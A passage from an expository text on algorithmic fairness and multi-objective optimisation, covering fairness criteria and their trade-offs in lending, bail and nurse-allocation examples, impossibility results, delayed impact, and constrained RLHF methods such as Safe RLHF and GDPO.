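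In the nurse programme, lowering the rural threshold to just below 0.4 enrols 25 more rural patients, of whom 10 need the place and 15 don't. The programme then reaches 30 of 40 rural emergencies, or 75 percent, which matches the urban figure. Equal opportunity therefore leads to five fewer correct decisions, because the change adds 10 correct enrolments and 15 incorrect ones. It also requires 25 more places, which a programme with a fixed number of nurses may not have.

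Equalised odds is harder to meet, because both rates have to match. No pair of fixed thresholds does this without enrolling everyone or no one, so the health system has to randomise. The best rule gives urban patients who score 0.8 a 72 percent chance of being enrolled, and rural patients who score 0.4 a 17 percent chance. The table gives the best rule under each definition, with averages where a rule is random.

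| Requirement | Urban places | Rural places | Emergencies reached, of 88 | Correct decisions, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 25 | 56 | 154 |
| Demographic parity | 45 | 45 | 64 | 150 |
| Equal opportunity | 45 | 50 | 66 | 149 |
| Equalised odds | 32.5 | 29.2 | 47.7 | 145.7 |

A model constrained to satisfy equalised odds reaches fewer emergencies than an unconstrained model. It meets the constraint largely by taking places from urban patients, which the definition of equalised odds permits.

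The losses also depend on the payoff function. If a missed emergency is twice as bad as a wasted place, the health system should enrol everyone whose score is above one-third. The programme would then reach 79 percent of urban emergencies and 75 percent of rural ones without any fairness constraint. Much of the original 25-point gap comes from valuing the two errors equally, and a designer who added a fairness cap without first checking the payoff function would miss that.

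Hardt and colleagues measured the losses on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. They assumed a lender that profits from a group of borrowers if more than 82 percent of them repay. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 percent, equalised odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. Demographic parity loses the least of the three in the nurse example but lost the most here, so the ranking depends on the data.

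Equalised odds costs the lender so much because the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one its scores predict worst. Hardt and colleagues regard this requirement as an advantage because it shifts the burden of the lender's uncertainty away from creditworthy people in poorly predicted groups, who bear it under ordinary profit maximisation. The lender bears it instead, and can reduce it by collecting better data.

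They also prove that if the original scores are close to the best possible, the adjusted decisions are close to the best that any method could achieve under the same definition of fairness. But applying the thresholds requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and an organisation may not have that information.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Worst-group learning, also called minimax fairness, chooses the model that minimises the largest F_a, where F_a is the average loss for group a. It does not require groups to be equal. This objective is the Chebyshev rule applied to groups, with equal weights and an ideal loss of zero. In practice, training moves weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss.

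In the nurse example, the original rule makes 21 wrong decisions about urban patients and 25 about rural ones. No other rule based on the same scores would make fewer than 25 rural errors, so worst-group learning keeps the original. Equal opportunity raises the rural errors to 30, because it counts only missed emergencies. Four extra mistakes about urban patients would satisfy a cap that required equal error rates, but they would help nobody and would not improve the worst-group result. To help rural patients, worst-group learning would have to find a better model, for instance one that better predicts which of the patients scoring 0.4 will have an emergency.

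*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) shows that this kind of waste occurs in practice. The researchers trained models to predict employment on three samples of American census data, adding an unfairness penalty of varying strength. In all three samples, the penalised models moved well away from the Pareto front of losses for men and women, so another model could have done better for one sex without doing worse for the other.

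Worst-group learning largely avoids this, although, like any Chebyshev rule, it can still select a dominated model when there are ties. But Tanji and colleagues point out that its effect on any particular fairness measure is unpredictable. The lower level of their two-level method trains a model on a weighted sum of the groups' losses, which keeps it on the Pareto front. The upper level adjusts those weights to improve whichever fairness measure the user has chosen. In their experiments, the method did better on the chosen measure than other Pareto-efficient methods, including worst-group learning, without reducing accuracy.

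The method can't close a gap between groups if the only way to do so is to make one group worse off without benefiting another. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself may count that as a fault. The guarantee that varying the weights reaches the whole Pareto front also assumes convex losses, which large neural networks don't have.

### Does fairness belong in training?

Many researchers assumed that thresholds were too crude to compete with methods built into training. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this assumption with about 11,000 models on six datasets, five from the American census and one on medical spending. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of standard learning algorithms and fairness methods with 50 random settings each. The fairness methods included the reductions algorithm.

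Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers usually made the threshold method equalise error rates exactly, while its competitors could leave a small gap and so lose less accuracy. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of the threshold method that accepts any chosen gap. Competing methods also often started from different underlying models, so a better result might only reflect better scores. To correct for this, they reset each fairness-trained model's group thresholds for accuracy alone, a step they call unprocessing, which shows how good the underlying scores are.

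They then took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and applied group thresholds to it for every size of gap. On every dataset, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of equalised odds, within the margin of error. The reductions algorithm was among the best of the rest, but it took roughly ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

Fairness methods applied during training can still be useful despite this result. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying model came from one of these methods. Cruz and Hardt infer that such methods help by producing better scores, perhaps partly because they use more computation, and that adjusting thresholds can then satisfy the fairness constraint. Hardt co-invented the threshold method and so may have an interest in its success, but the code and detailed results are public. The study covers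 only tabular data, not images or text, and only one fairness criterion, equalised odds.

Later work mostly supports the finding, with conditions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, prove that for decisions with more than two options, a reductions method and an adjustment after training both approach the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness as data increase. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) concludes that when predicting a quantity, such as a salary, developers can concentrate on building the best ordinary model and adjust it afterwards. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on artificial records, generated with added noise to protect people's privacy. Adjustment after training reduced disparities most there too, but one of the three techniques,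 designed to preserve calibration, was unreliable.

*ABCFair* (2024) found that both the reductions algorithm and Cruz and Hardt's thresholds performed much worse when users needed a graded score instead of a yes or no. A doctor who wants to see a patient's probability of an emergency, and not just a recommendation, needs such a score. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, enforces fairness on held-out data because overfitting can make the fairness gaps measured on training data misleading.

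For yes-or-no decisions from tabular data, Cruz and Hardt's experiments are good evidence against the older view that methods built into training typically give the best trade-off. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still takes that view. Cruz and Hardt's method needs each person's group when it makes a decision, so the reductions algorithm remains useful where the group is known only in the training data.

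### Constraining decisions and their consequences

The methods so far constrain a classifier's outputs, but a health system also has to divide its nurses' time. Forecasts that are equally accurate for each group may not lead to a fair division. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, train a predictor on three losses together: its prediction error, the difference in that error between groups, and the regret of the resulting decision. Regret is the fairness lost by acting on predictions instead of the truth.

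Suppose an urban and a rural patient share three hours of nurse time, and each gains one unit of benefit per hour. The health system scores each division of the time as −(1/u₁ + 1/u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the patients' benefits. This measure belongs to the family that Wang and Chen use, and it penalises very low benefits heavily. With correct predictions, each patient gets 1.5 hours, and the score is −1.33. If the model instead predicts that the rural patient gains only 0.25 units per hour, maximising the same formula gives that patient two hours, to make up for the low predicted benefit, and the urban patient one. The true score is then −1.5, so the regret, which is the value lost because of the wrong prediction, is 0.17. The biased prediction makes the division unfair to the urban patient even though the rule for dividing the time is fair.

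Wang and Chen also describe the opposite failure, in which a health system corrects the forecasts but then allocates the time to maximize total benefit. This can still leave the disadvantaged group with little. In training, Wang and Chen combine the three losses using a weighted sum or methods like multiple-gradient descent.

Equal treatment can also have unequal consequences. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action fairness from outcome fairness. Action fairness means that similar people in different groups have the same chance of a given decision, and outcome fairness means that they can expect the same benefit. In the paper's data from a government training programme for entrepreneurs, one demographic group was nearly 20 percent less likely than another to secure an internship. Problems with transport or childcare could produce such a gap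 even if admissions treated both groups equally.

The two kinds of fairness can be impossible to combine. Suppose training raises the chance of an internship from 20 to 50 percent for urban applicants and from 10 to 40 percent for similar rural ones. If both groups have the same chance of admission, the urban group stays 10 points ahead, whatever that chance is. Admitting every rural applicant and two-thirds of the urban ones gives both groups a 40 percent chance of an internship, but makes admission unequal. If training raised the rural chance only to 15 percent, no admissions policy could equalise the outcomes, because even untrained urban applicants would have a 20 percent chance.

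Bian and colleagues work out when fair policies exist. When none exist, they use a Chebyshev method to search for the best trade-offs between action fairness, outcome fairness and the decision-maker's main goal, such as revenue. On the training data and on Belgian car insurance records, they report that both kinds of fairness improved with a modest loss in the main goal.

### The priorities implied by a cap

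Any cap implies an unusual utility function. If the two enrolment rates may differ by at most 4 points, reducing the difference from 4 points to 1 has no value, while reducing it from 5 to 4 is worth any number of wrong decisions. This can be accurate for an employer bound by a four-fifths rule, who may face legal trouble only below the threshold. But a health authority that dislikes unequal access probably cares about every point of the gap, and would accept only a limited number of wrong decisions to reduce it.

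In the nurse programme, narrowing the enrolment gap by one point means enrolling one more rural patient who scores 0.4, which loses 0.2 correct decisions on average. An authority willing to give up 0.3 correct decisions per point should close the whole 20-point gap, while one willing to give up only 0.1 should not narrow it at all. Neither would choose to stop at the cap of 4 points.

The cap also stays in place regardless of how many correct decisions it sacrifices. Suppose that the 25 rural patients who score 0.4 had scored 0.2 instead. Meeting the same cap would then sacrifice 0.6 correct decisions per point, or about ten in all instead of three. The racial caps in the bail study sacrificed little because they mostly swapped people with similar risks, but a cap doesn't ensure that the people swapped will have similar risks.

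A cap can even reward indefensible choices. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses rules that require the people accepted from each group to succeed at the same rate. If accepting a small group's best candidates would raise its success rate above a larger group's, the most profitable way to comply can be to reject them and accept the small group's weakest candidates instead.

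Decision-makers can check how much a cap sacrifices on the main objective by looking at the multiplier at the end of training. In the worked example, the multiplier settles at 0.20, where enrolling a rural patient who scores 0.4 is neither better nor worse than refusing. With the lower scores, it would settle at 0.60. An authority can review the multiplier whenever engineers retrain the model and decide whether the cap is still worthwhile.

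## Conflicts among fairness criteria and between fairness and welfare

In the nurse programme, calibrated scores still led to unequal error rates. Two proofs show that this kind of conflict is usually unavoidable. Both arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer of the risk-rating tool replied, also correctly, that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-rated defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

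### Two impossibility results

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how the two claims are connected. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. The base rate p is the share of the whole group that reoffends.

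In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each of these correct ratings there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong ratings by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

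| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Don't reoffend but rated high risk | 233 | 140 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

If a high rating adds a year to a sentence, people who would never reoffend serve about three months longer on average if they are in the first group than if they are in the second.

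Under the formula, the error rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the PPV is 1, meaning that nobody wrongly receives a high rating. Neither condition held in Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Someone therefore has to choose which of the three quantities may differ. Keeping the PPV equal and lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would have meant missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ by using a separate cut-off for each group.

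Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no ratings. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

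The core of the proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If x is the average score of people without the outcome and y is the average for people with it, then

(1 − p)x + py = p

The other two conditions require the same x and y in both groups. With base rates of 0.48 and 0.40, as in the nurse programme, the two equations have a single solution, x = 0 and y = 1, which only a perfect predictor can achieve. The programme's scores average 0.66 for urban patients who have an emergency and 0.55 for rural patients who have one.

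All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Equal base rates don't guarantee the conditions, though giving everyone the shared base rate as their score would satisfy them. Even if small violations are allowed, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a judge's estimates would not avoid the conflict.

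### What unequal error rates show

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equal error rates are a poor fairness criterion, even apart from their conflict with other criteria. They start from a payoff function. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain every defendant whose risk of committing one is at least 50 percent, regardless of group. This rule treats people with the same risk the same way, but it usually produces unequal error rates.

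Suppose that every defendant has either a 70 or a 30 percent risk of reoffending. Group 1 has 500 people at each level, and group 2 has 200 at the higher level and 800 at the lower. A judge detains everyone at 70 percent. In group 1, this detains 150 of the 500 people who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 30 percent. In group 2, it detains 60 of 620, or about 10 percent. The judge has applied the same standard to both groups, and the rates differ only because a larger share of group 1 is at the higher risk level.

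To raise group 2's rate to 30 percent, the judge would have to detain 180 more of its members, each with a 30 percent risk. To lower group 1's rate to 10 percent, the judge would have to release about 340 people with a 70 percent risk. Many of the resulting crimes would probably harm people in group 1, since most victims of violent crime know the offender.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also object to other criteria. Removing group membership from the inputs can be unfair to women, who reoffend less often than men with similar records. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who read equal scores as equal risk would treat women too harshly. Calibration is a weak safeguard because a bank that predicts default from an applicant's neighbourhood alone can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy minority applicants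 who live in poor areas.

The main reply is that the recorded risks may be biased, because court records cover arrests and convictions rather than all crimes. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but the police catch 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates will be 0.40 and 0.30, and a model calibrated to those records will assign the first group a higher average risk even though the groups differ only in how they are policed. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, so this kind of error could be large.

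Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that biased arrest records are a problem with no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less biased than arrests for minor offences. But error rates are calculated from the same records, so bias in the records does not justify requiring equal error rates. For example, someone who was predicted to reoffend, and did so without being caught, counts as a false positive. Unequal error rates are therefore a reason to investigate both the cut-off and the label, but they do not prove discrimination by themselves.

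### Constraints that harm the people they protect

A fairness constraint can also cause harm after the decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose customers gain credit-score points when they repay a loan and lose points when they default.

In an invented example of the model, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150, so a borrower's score rises on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it makes money on average only if the chance is above 0.8. In the disadvantaged group, 20 percent of applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 30 percent have a 0.7 chance and 50 percent have a 0.5 chance. The table shows how the group's average score changes as the bank lends to more of its members, starting with those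 most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (maximum profit) | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.8 |
| 90% | −2.3 |

In the other group, 90 percent of applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.5 chance, so the bank lends to 90 percent of them. Suppose the law requires demographic parity. If the disadvantaged group makes up less than a quarter of applicants, the bank's most profitable way to comply is to lend to 90 percent of each group, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls. If the group makes up between a quarter and a half of applicants, the bank does better by lending to 50 percent of each group, and the disadvantaged group ends up better off than under profit maximisation.

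In a model of bank lending, Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither is always safer than the other. Equal opportunity can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a constraint. Profit maximisation never lowers the average score, but only because they assume that the bank's lending standard is stricter than it needs to be to protect borrowers' scores. If the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, it lends too little, and a constraint that pushes it to lend more is more likely to help.

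The model treats a refused applicant's score as unchanged. It also uses the credit score as a proxy for well-being, although someone who needed the money for medical treatment might be glad of a loan even after defaulting on it. Despite these simplifications, the model refutes the assumption that a fairness constraint necessarily helps the group it favours.

*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) cites a related result by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, that a decision-maker who always prefers the fairer of two classifiers can end up with one that is better for none of the groups. Equalising error rates in the nurse programme by making extra mistakes would have been a simple case.

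One response is to constrain the delayed effect itself. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a policy with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate the delayed effect from the outcomes of earlier decisions and use the estimate as a reward. Both approaches need data on people's later lives, which many institutions don't collect.

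### Valuing the consequences directly

A designer who aims to improve people's lives can put that aim into the objective. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, if that limit were high enough, the bank would lend to 50 percent of the group and no more.

Rolf and colleagues give each person two scores, the expected profit p from selecting them and the expected change w in welfare. The policy selects everyone for whom

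(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0

where α sets the weight on welfare. An applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying brings the bank an expected loss of 0.5 and gains 7.5 points, so the policy approves the loan once α reaches about 0.06. An applicant with a 0.5 chance costs the bank money and loses points too. No value of α between 0 and 1 would approve that loan, but demographic parity could.

A test of the rule on 39,817 YouTube videos used views to measure profit and an estimate of whether each video promotes a conspiracy theory to measure quality. Compared with the policy that maximized engagement, one that gave up 0.1 percent of engagement raised average quality by 1.1 percent. With α at 0.8, gaining a further 0.3 percent in quality meant giving up 5.2 percent of engagement. A platform that cared only slightly about quality could therefore have improved it while losing almost no engagement.

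The method depends on good estimates of welfare, which are usually harder to get than estimates of profit. In another test, Rolf and colleagues chose which abalone, a kind of shellfish, to harvest, and assumed that harvesting older animals was better for the ecosystem. A model trained on 33 animals still gave a useful range of trade-offs. A model trained on 16 estimated welfare so poorly that giving its estimates any weight made the harvest worse for the ecosystem.

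Rolf and colleagues also show that maximising profit under demographic parity gives the same decisions as their rule does with certain welfare scores. These scores count selecting someone from the disadvantaged group as a gain and selecting someone from the advantaged group as a loss, though few supporters of parity would say that a loan to a member of the advantaged group makes the world worse.

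In *Learning to Be Fair*, Alex Chohlas-Wood, Madison Coots and colleagues (2021) use stakeholders' preferences to decide how to trade fairness against welfare. Their example is a programme that pays for rides to court. Suppose it has 2,000 dollars, and a ride costs 20 dollars for one racial group and 40 for another that lives further away. Equal spending buys 75 rides, while spending everything on the nearer group buys 100. Maximising rides leaves the more distant group with none, but requiring equal spending could mean that more people miss court and face penalties. The researchers ask stakeholders how they would balance equal spending against court appearances, then search for the policy that best fits the answers. That policy can lie anywhere between the two extremes. It depends on the quality of the answers, and stakeholders may disagree.

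### Constraints as rights and legal duties

Constraints can be justified even when they don't improve average welfare. If an employer rejects a qualified applicant because of her race, a benefit to other people does not answer her complaint. That is why people often express rights as limits on a decision instead of weights in an objective. Constraints are also easier to enforce, because a regulator can count how many people from each group a bank accepts. If the bank calculates its own welfare scores, it can choose figures that justify what it already wanted to do. The abalone test also suggests that when welfare estimates are poor enough, it is better not to use them.

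The law recognises some duties of this kind, although they rarely match the statistical criteria. Corbett-Davies and Goel reviewed American law as it stood in 2018. The Constitution barred government bodies from acting with a discriminatory purpose, and courts were suspicious of decisions that used race explicitly. In employment and housing, statutes also prohibited practices with an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the intent. For example, the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. In 1971, the Supreme Court found the rule illegal because a diploma had little to do with doing the job well.

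This duty covers only unjustified disparities. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been legal, so the duty doesn't require demographic parity. Suspicion of explicit racial classification can also count against fairness methods, since many of them set a different cut-off for each group. An engineer who adopts a parity constraint to comply with the law may therefore be enforcing something it doesn't require, and the method used may be illegal.

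A system can respect rights and also weigh consequences. Designers can set a few absolute limits, such as never using race to an applicant's disadvantage, and compare the remaining options by their consequences. They still have to decide which aims should be absolute limits.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

On a fixed set of records, a constraint can't improve the best achievable accuracy, because it only removes options. The size of the effect varies. The racial caps in the New York bail study barely changed the results, while demographic parity reduced a simulated lender's profit by about 30 percent. De Unánue and Sobrino cite work by Kit Rodolfa and colleagues, who found across several public-policy projects that the loss of accuracy was often negligible. They suggest that developers who try many choices of data, features and model find better combinations of accuracy and fairness than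 they would with a single model.

Researchers also disagree about why fairness and accuracy conflict when they do. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes one view that the conflict reflects real differences in qualification between groups, and another that it comes from labels biased against the disadvantaged group. If the labels are biased, some of the lost accuracy is only a worse match to incorrect labels.

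Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the conflict can also come from measuring it before the decisions have changed anyone. They trained lending policies with different weights on fairness, let each policy's loans change the applicants' credit scores, and then applied the same policy to the changed population. A policy on the Pareto front before deployment could be dominated afterwards by a fairer one.

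This can happen because of applicants near the lender's break-even point. In one experiment, the lender earned 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default, so on average it broke even on someone with a five-in-six (about 0.83) chance of repaying. If repaying raises that person's chance of repaying the next loan to, say, 0.88, the next loan has an expected profit of 6 × 0.88 − 5 = 0.28. Lending to people slightly below the break-even point therefore costs little now and can make them profitable borrowers later.

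The study simulated 500,000 applicants using American credit data, in which 12 percent were Black and 88 percent white. It measured fairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group, much as worst-group learning does. A default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points. Fairness weights below about 0.09 were dominated when repayment raised the score by 37.5 points, those below about 0.19 when it raised the score by 75, and those below about 0.27 when it raised the score by 150. In the 75-point case, moving to a weight of 0.19 lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. Both the lender and the worse-off group did better than under a policy that ignored fairness.

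The result depends on the definition of fairness. When the researchers instead measured the gap between the groups' rejection rates, the lender closed it partly by raising the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700. It lost good customers from this larger group, and its losses after deployment were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. The conflict disappeared only when fairness had a small weight and meant accepting more people without rejecting others.

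These simulations cover one round of lending and assume that a higher score makes a borrower more likely to repay, as it might if the loan paid for training that led to a better job. If repaying raises the score without improving the borrower's finances, the lender's later gain disappears. Even so, the simulations are consistent with the earlier lending model, in which modest extra lending helped the disadvantaged group and a large amount harmed it.

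Accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. In a last experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that defaults lowered scores and that nothing could raise them, and judged the lender by how many applicants it classified correctly. As the fairness weight rose from zero, Black applicants became less creditworthy because more of them took loans they could not repay. The lender's accuracy after deployment improved because more of the people it rejected would have defaulted.

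## Several rewards in reinforcement learning and language models

The lending simulations covered a single round of loans, but many decisions come in sequences, with each decision affecting the next. A doctor treating chronic pain adjusts the drugs at every visit, and this month's dose affects how well next month's will work. Reinforcement learning trains a system to make such sequences of decisions. At each step, the system observes the current state, such as the patient's symptoms and past drugs, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the return, which is the total reward over the whole sequence.

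With several objectives, the reward becomes a vector, which is a list with one number per objective. For the pain patient it could be (relief, alertness). The return adds up each entry separately:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the reward vector at the first step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1 and the patient scores (6, 3) in the first month and (4, 8) in the second, the return is (10, 11). One policy may have the better return on relief and another on alertness, so someone still has to choose a rule that turns the vector into a single number, usually a weighted sum.

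### Averaging before or after valuing

Because outcomes are uncertain, training works with averages. A designer can average the return vectors over many patients and then score the average, or score each patient's return vector and then average the scores. The two methods give the same answer when the score is a weighted sum, but they can give different answers under other scoring rules.

Suppose a doctor scores treatments on relief and alertness, and values each treatment by the lower of its two scores because the patient needs some of both. One drug scores 10 for relief and 0 for alertness, a second scores 0 for relief and 10 for alertness, and a third scores 4 for each. The doctor could toss a coin between the first two or prescribe the third.

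| Treatment | Average first, then value | Value first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | smaller of 5 and 5 = 5 | average of 0 and 0 = 0 |
| Certain (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

As in the earlier painkiller example, a clinician treating one patient should value each possible outcome before averaging, because no patient experiences the average. A planner who cares about totals across a population can average the outcomes first and then value the result. Researchers call the clinician's measure the expected scalarised return and the planner's the scalarised expected return.

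Repeated treatment complicates the choice. If the patient can take the first drug one month and the second the next, the two-month return is (10, 10), worth 10, while two months of the third drug are worth 8. Tossing a new coin each month gives (10, 10) only half the time and otherwise (20, 0) or (0, 20), so its average value is 5. The better policy has to remember what the patient has already received. (Someone who can't bear a month without relief would value each month separately, and would still choose the third drug.)

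Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that policies that depend on past rewards can treat objectives more fairly than policies that depend only on the current state. They also find that randomised policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, but this depends on averaging each objective's returns first and then giving the most weight to the worst-served objective, as their measure does. With weights of 0.7 on the smaller score and 0.3 on the larger, always prescribing the first drug scores 3, the certain (4, 4) scores 4 and the coin toss scores 5. If the doctor applied the weights to each patient's outcome before averaging, the coin toss would score only 3.

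### Separate models of help and harm

For a language model, a system that writes text in response to a prompt, nobody has a formula for the reward of a good answer. Developers therefore learn one from people, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns a score r for each answer so that

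P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

In the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean a 50 percent chance of preferring either answer, and a lead of 2 points means an 88 percent chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

When a rater only picks the better of two answers, the choice doesn't record how the rater weighed different criteria. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply follows the request better but a refusal is safer, so the rater has to balance helpfulness against harm.

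Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept the two apart. Paid crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks trained a cost model C, which gives harmful answers a score above zero and safe ones a score below it. The training problem is:

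maximise average R subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d sets a safety margin. As in the fairness methods, a Lagrange multiplier λ puts a price on breaking the limit, so the language model trains on R − λC. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method beyond text, gives the rule as

new ln λ = ln λ + α·λ·J

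where α is a step size and J is a running average of the cost. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J is 0.5, λ rises to about 1.05. If J then falls to −0.5, λ drops back to about 1.

The researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers harmful on the researchers' own test prompts, and 2.45 percent after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, raters would prefer its answers to the original model's about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness. When the language model GPT-4 judged the answers, the gains were 245 for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

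Separating the questions also made the raters more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one aim to the other. GPT-4 judged the middle weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the adjustable multiplier on both aims. These results don't rule out fixed weights, because the multiplier also ends up near some particular value, and a finer search around that value might have closed part of the gap. Setting a limit has the practical advantage of finding the weight during a single training run.

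### What came after Safe RLHF

The limit in Safe RLHF applies to an average, so the problem of order returns. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1 and the model meets the limit, although one person received a very harmful answer. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit for each answer separately, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce it on every answer.

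*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three successors that address this. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model is safe. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning, without reinforcement learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

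In his thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) notes that methods with a moving multiplier often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate, as the multiplier did in the nurse programme. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead.

### When adding up rewards loses information

Developers also train language models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct and whether it keeps to a length limit. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO adds up each answer's rewards. It then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average total and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the totals are. Training makes answers with a high advantage more likely.

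Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that normalizing the total reward within each group can erase differences between groups. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two answers per group. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are again −0.707 and 0.707. An answer that meets both aims therefore gets the same advantage as an answer that meets only one.

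Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. When the answers total 0 and 1, they differ on only one reward, so the advantages stay at ±0.707. When they total 0 and 2, they differ on both rewards, and the advantages become ±1.414. A final rescaling across the whole training batch stops the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. With equal weights, however, GDPO can't distinguish three answers that total 1 each if two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. Each answer's two normalised rewards cancel out, so all three get the same advantage, although Liu and colleagues claim that the method would distinguish them.

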